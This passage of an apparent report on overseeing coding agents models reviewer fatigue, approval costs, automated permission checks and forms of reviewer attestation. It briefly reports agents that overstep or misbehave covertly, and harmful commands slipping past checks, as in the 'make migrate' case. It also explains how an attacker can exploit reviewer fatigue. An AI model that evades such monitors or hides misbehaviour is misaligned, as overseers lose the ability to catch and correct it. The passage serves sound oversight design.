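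r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A person with a capacity of 25 is therefore 50% reliable after 50 reviews and reaches the minimum after 65.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents and looked for the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through, counting both those the guard allowed and those the tired reviewer approved.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
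|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, letting the guard decide some actions alone was safer than sending the reviewer everything, because a reviewer who gets too many actions is exhausted when a dangerous one arrives. But if the guard sends too few, it lets dangerous ones through itself.

These results come from a model, not a trial with people, and they follow from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed. The best shares are also a poor guide for most companies, because 83 of the study's 125 actions were labelled dangerous. A company whose agents propose one dangerous action in a hundred would presumably want to send people a far smaller share. Including the cost of the reviewer's time, which the model omits, would lower the best share further.

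The idea of a reviewer who tires comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), who trained an AI system to account for how much work a person has already done before handing them another case. Their system was more accurate than methods that assume people never tire. Anthropic's testers also became less vigilant, which fits the general idea, though they missed most dangerous commands even when fresh.

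If the model is roughly right, reviewing everything would make reviewers less reliable, on top of costing $6,000. Splitting 1,000 reviews among 12 or 13 people gives each about 80 a day. With a capacity of 25, their average reliability would be about 65%, compared with 94% for someone who does 40.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious guard sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer approved the malicious one 40% of the time. With a guard that sent only 26%, the reviewer didn't tire until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions, but then the attack began to work as well. Sending fewer actions therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

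Some evidence from outside such simulations suggests that concentrating attention helps. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues of agents that misbehave covertly. Sending only selected cases to people caught about 15% more of the misbehaviour than spreading oversight across every case, with false alarms held at 1%. That gain may not carry over to ordinary software work.

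### Costs that money leaves out

An agent usually has to wait while a person reviews its action. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) notes that agents at the company spend more time waiting for people than working, though the company's study doesn't discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. An overnight wait may be harmless for a monthly report but harmful during an outage. A company can let the agent do other work while it waits, but has to stop it from taking steps that depend on the answer. Otherwise, as Jarmak points out, the reviewer may reject the action after the damage is done.

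Hurrying the reviewer to shorten the wait is risky. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists in which time pressure increased the severity, but not the frequency, of errors caused by trusting an AI system.

False rejections also waste work. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action refused about 6% of the actions their task required. Others were asked only about actions that an automated check had not already allowed, and about 3% of the required actions did not go ahead. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its own check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents inside the company. Such mistakes often waste little work, because the agent is told the reason and tries another way.

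A stricter check would catch more but could overwhelm the reviewers. The fast first stage of Anthropic's check missed about 7% of 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped, while the full check missed 17%. But the first stage also flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. If the company in the example sent everything flagged at that stage to its reviewers, they would get about 85 false alarms a day, more than twice the 40 reviews it budgeted for.

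Measuring how well people review requires monitoring them at work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend some of this monitoring, but they call it a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data in performance evaluations. Staff may accept a break or retraining after missing a planted error more readily than a fine, but these milder responses give someone who deliberately approves without reviewing less reason to start.

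People also tend to dislike interfaces that make them think. Jarmak argues that a team will remove the feature that makes such an interface work if it judges the interface only by user satisfaction, but will get meaningless answers and workarounds if it ignores complaints. It is better to measure how many faults people catch, how long they take and how often they bypass the step. A company can limit the annoyance by asking demanding questions only about actions that could do serious harm.

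### Whether a person should approve every action

Automated checks are now so cheap that paying for human approval needs a justification. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that costs $0.019 per task and takes a median of 3.2 seconds per command. Even if each of the company's 1,000 actions were a separate task, checking them all would cost $19.

Automated checks can also catch more than people do, as Anthropic's tester study found. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

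*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's view that people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. It adds that several sources now favour graduated autonomy, in which the kind of human oversight depends on the task's length and stakes.

One reason to keep human reviewers is that automated checks miss some harmful actions. Wu and colleagues gave agents ordinary requests that required running a tool with harmful code hidden inside it. With Claude Code's built-in check, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm. In one, the user asked for a database migration with the command "make migrate", which also deleted three tables. The check allowed the command because its text didn't show the deletion.

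But a person who read only the same command would probably have allowed it too. Wu and colleagues reduced the harm by running each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and giving another AI model a short report of what changed. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in check with this method, harm fell to 6.9%. In the migration, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the data and ran only the migration. A company could show the same report to a human overseer.

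Like any trial run, this method might miss malicious code that does nothing harmful until it reaches the real system. Wu and colleagues still recommend human review when the stakes are high. Willison distrusts AI-based protections because they don't behave the same way every time, and prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers who see only rare cases keep up their skills by regularly doing the underlying task without AI. They also recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together. This replaces many small prompts with one larger decision, but it suits only work that the company can undo.

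People can use the time they save to review plans, where they already push back more often, but they may defer to the agent there too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of four decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because both options were defensible, the experiment doesn't show that the specialists would have accepted a bad plan, but it suggests that a plan a person has approved may reflect the agent's judgement more than theirs.

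Setting limits in advance is also harder than it sounds. Yan had 35 people write a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask", which postpones the decision, for 114 of the 140 rules. When the prompts came, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond their instructions, compared with 40% among people who decided on each action individually. Overall, the group with rules blocked only about 40% of such actions, compared with 60% in the other group.

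On balance, companies should stop asking people to approve routine actions that are easy to undo, provided they have tested the automated check on known faults. Yan's participants averaged about eight seconds on each of their 18 decisions. That may be enough time to judge a plainly worded request to buy travel insurance, but not to work out what a migration does to an invoice job. Companies can use the time saved on routine approvals to review irreversible actions, question plans and set limits that software enforces automatically.

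It also needs to keep testing the automated check, and reviewing a few random actions is a slow way to do that. In the priced example, two faults a day remain among the 960 actions that nobody reviews. Ten extra random reviews a day would catch one about every 80 days. Running planted errors through the check would reveal its weaknesses much sooner.

### Choosing the evidence for each kind of action

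The costs in this table exclude the $6 cost of the review. They use the rates in the priced example where available, and otherwise assume that a written objection takes two minutes and a second person does a full six-minute review.

| Form of attestation | What it reveals | Cheapest way to fake it | Added cost per reviewed action | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the action's effects | Whether the overseer knew what the action would do | Copy the agent's description or ask another AI model | $1, plus a trial run | Database changes and other actions the company can rehearse |
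| Written objection or reason | A fact about the action that someone else can check | Have an AI model write it | $2 | Unusual changes that a knowledgeable colleague will read |
| Live questions on one approval in 20 | Whether the overseer understands that action | Read the command when the call comes, or get answers from an AI model | $1, or $2.50 with preparation | A small number of high-stakes approvals |
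| Planted errors | How often the overseer catches known kinds of fault | Recognise the plants, or paste every command into an AI model | $0.30, plus the cost of making them | A steady stream of similar requests |
| Sign-off with a penalty for damage | Who is answerable, but little about the review | Sign without reading and hope | $2.57 in average penalties for a careful overseer | Actions whose damage is easy to trace, with an overseer who can refuse them |
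| Independent second review | Disagreements, and faults that one person missed | Both people copy the same AI model | $6 | Irreversible actions that could do great damage |
| Record of the review | Approvals too fast to be real, and evidence nobody opened | Leave the request open and click every link | Almost nothing once the software exists | Any approval, especially for choosing which ones to ask about |

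Using an AI model is among the easiest ways to fake most of these forms, and people may repeat an agent's reasoning without meaning to cheat. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the specialists in their study to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This is another reason to look for facts that the agent never supplied.

The choice also depends on who will rely on the approval. A catch rate may be enough for a manager, but a customer who lost money on one payment needs evidence about that payment. The company has to collect that evidence when it approves the payment, so it needs to decide in advance which payments are large enough to justify the cost.
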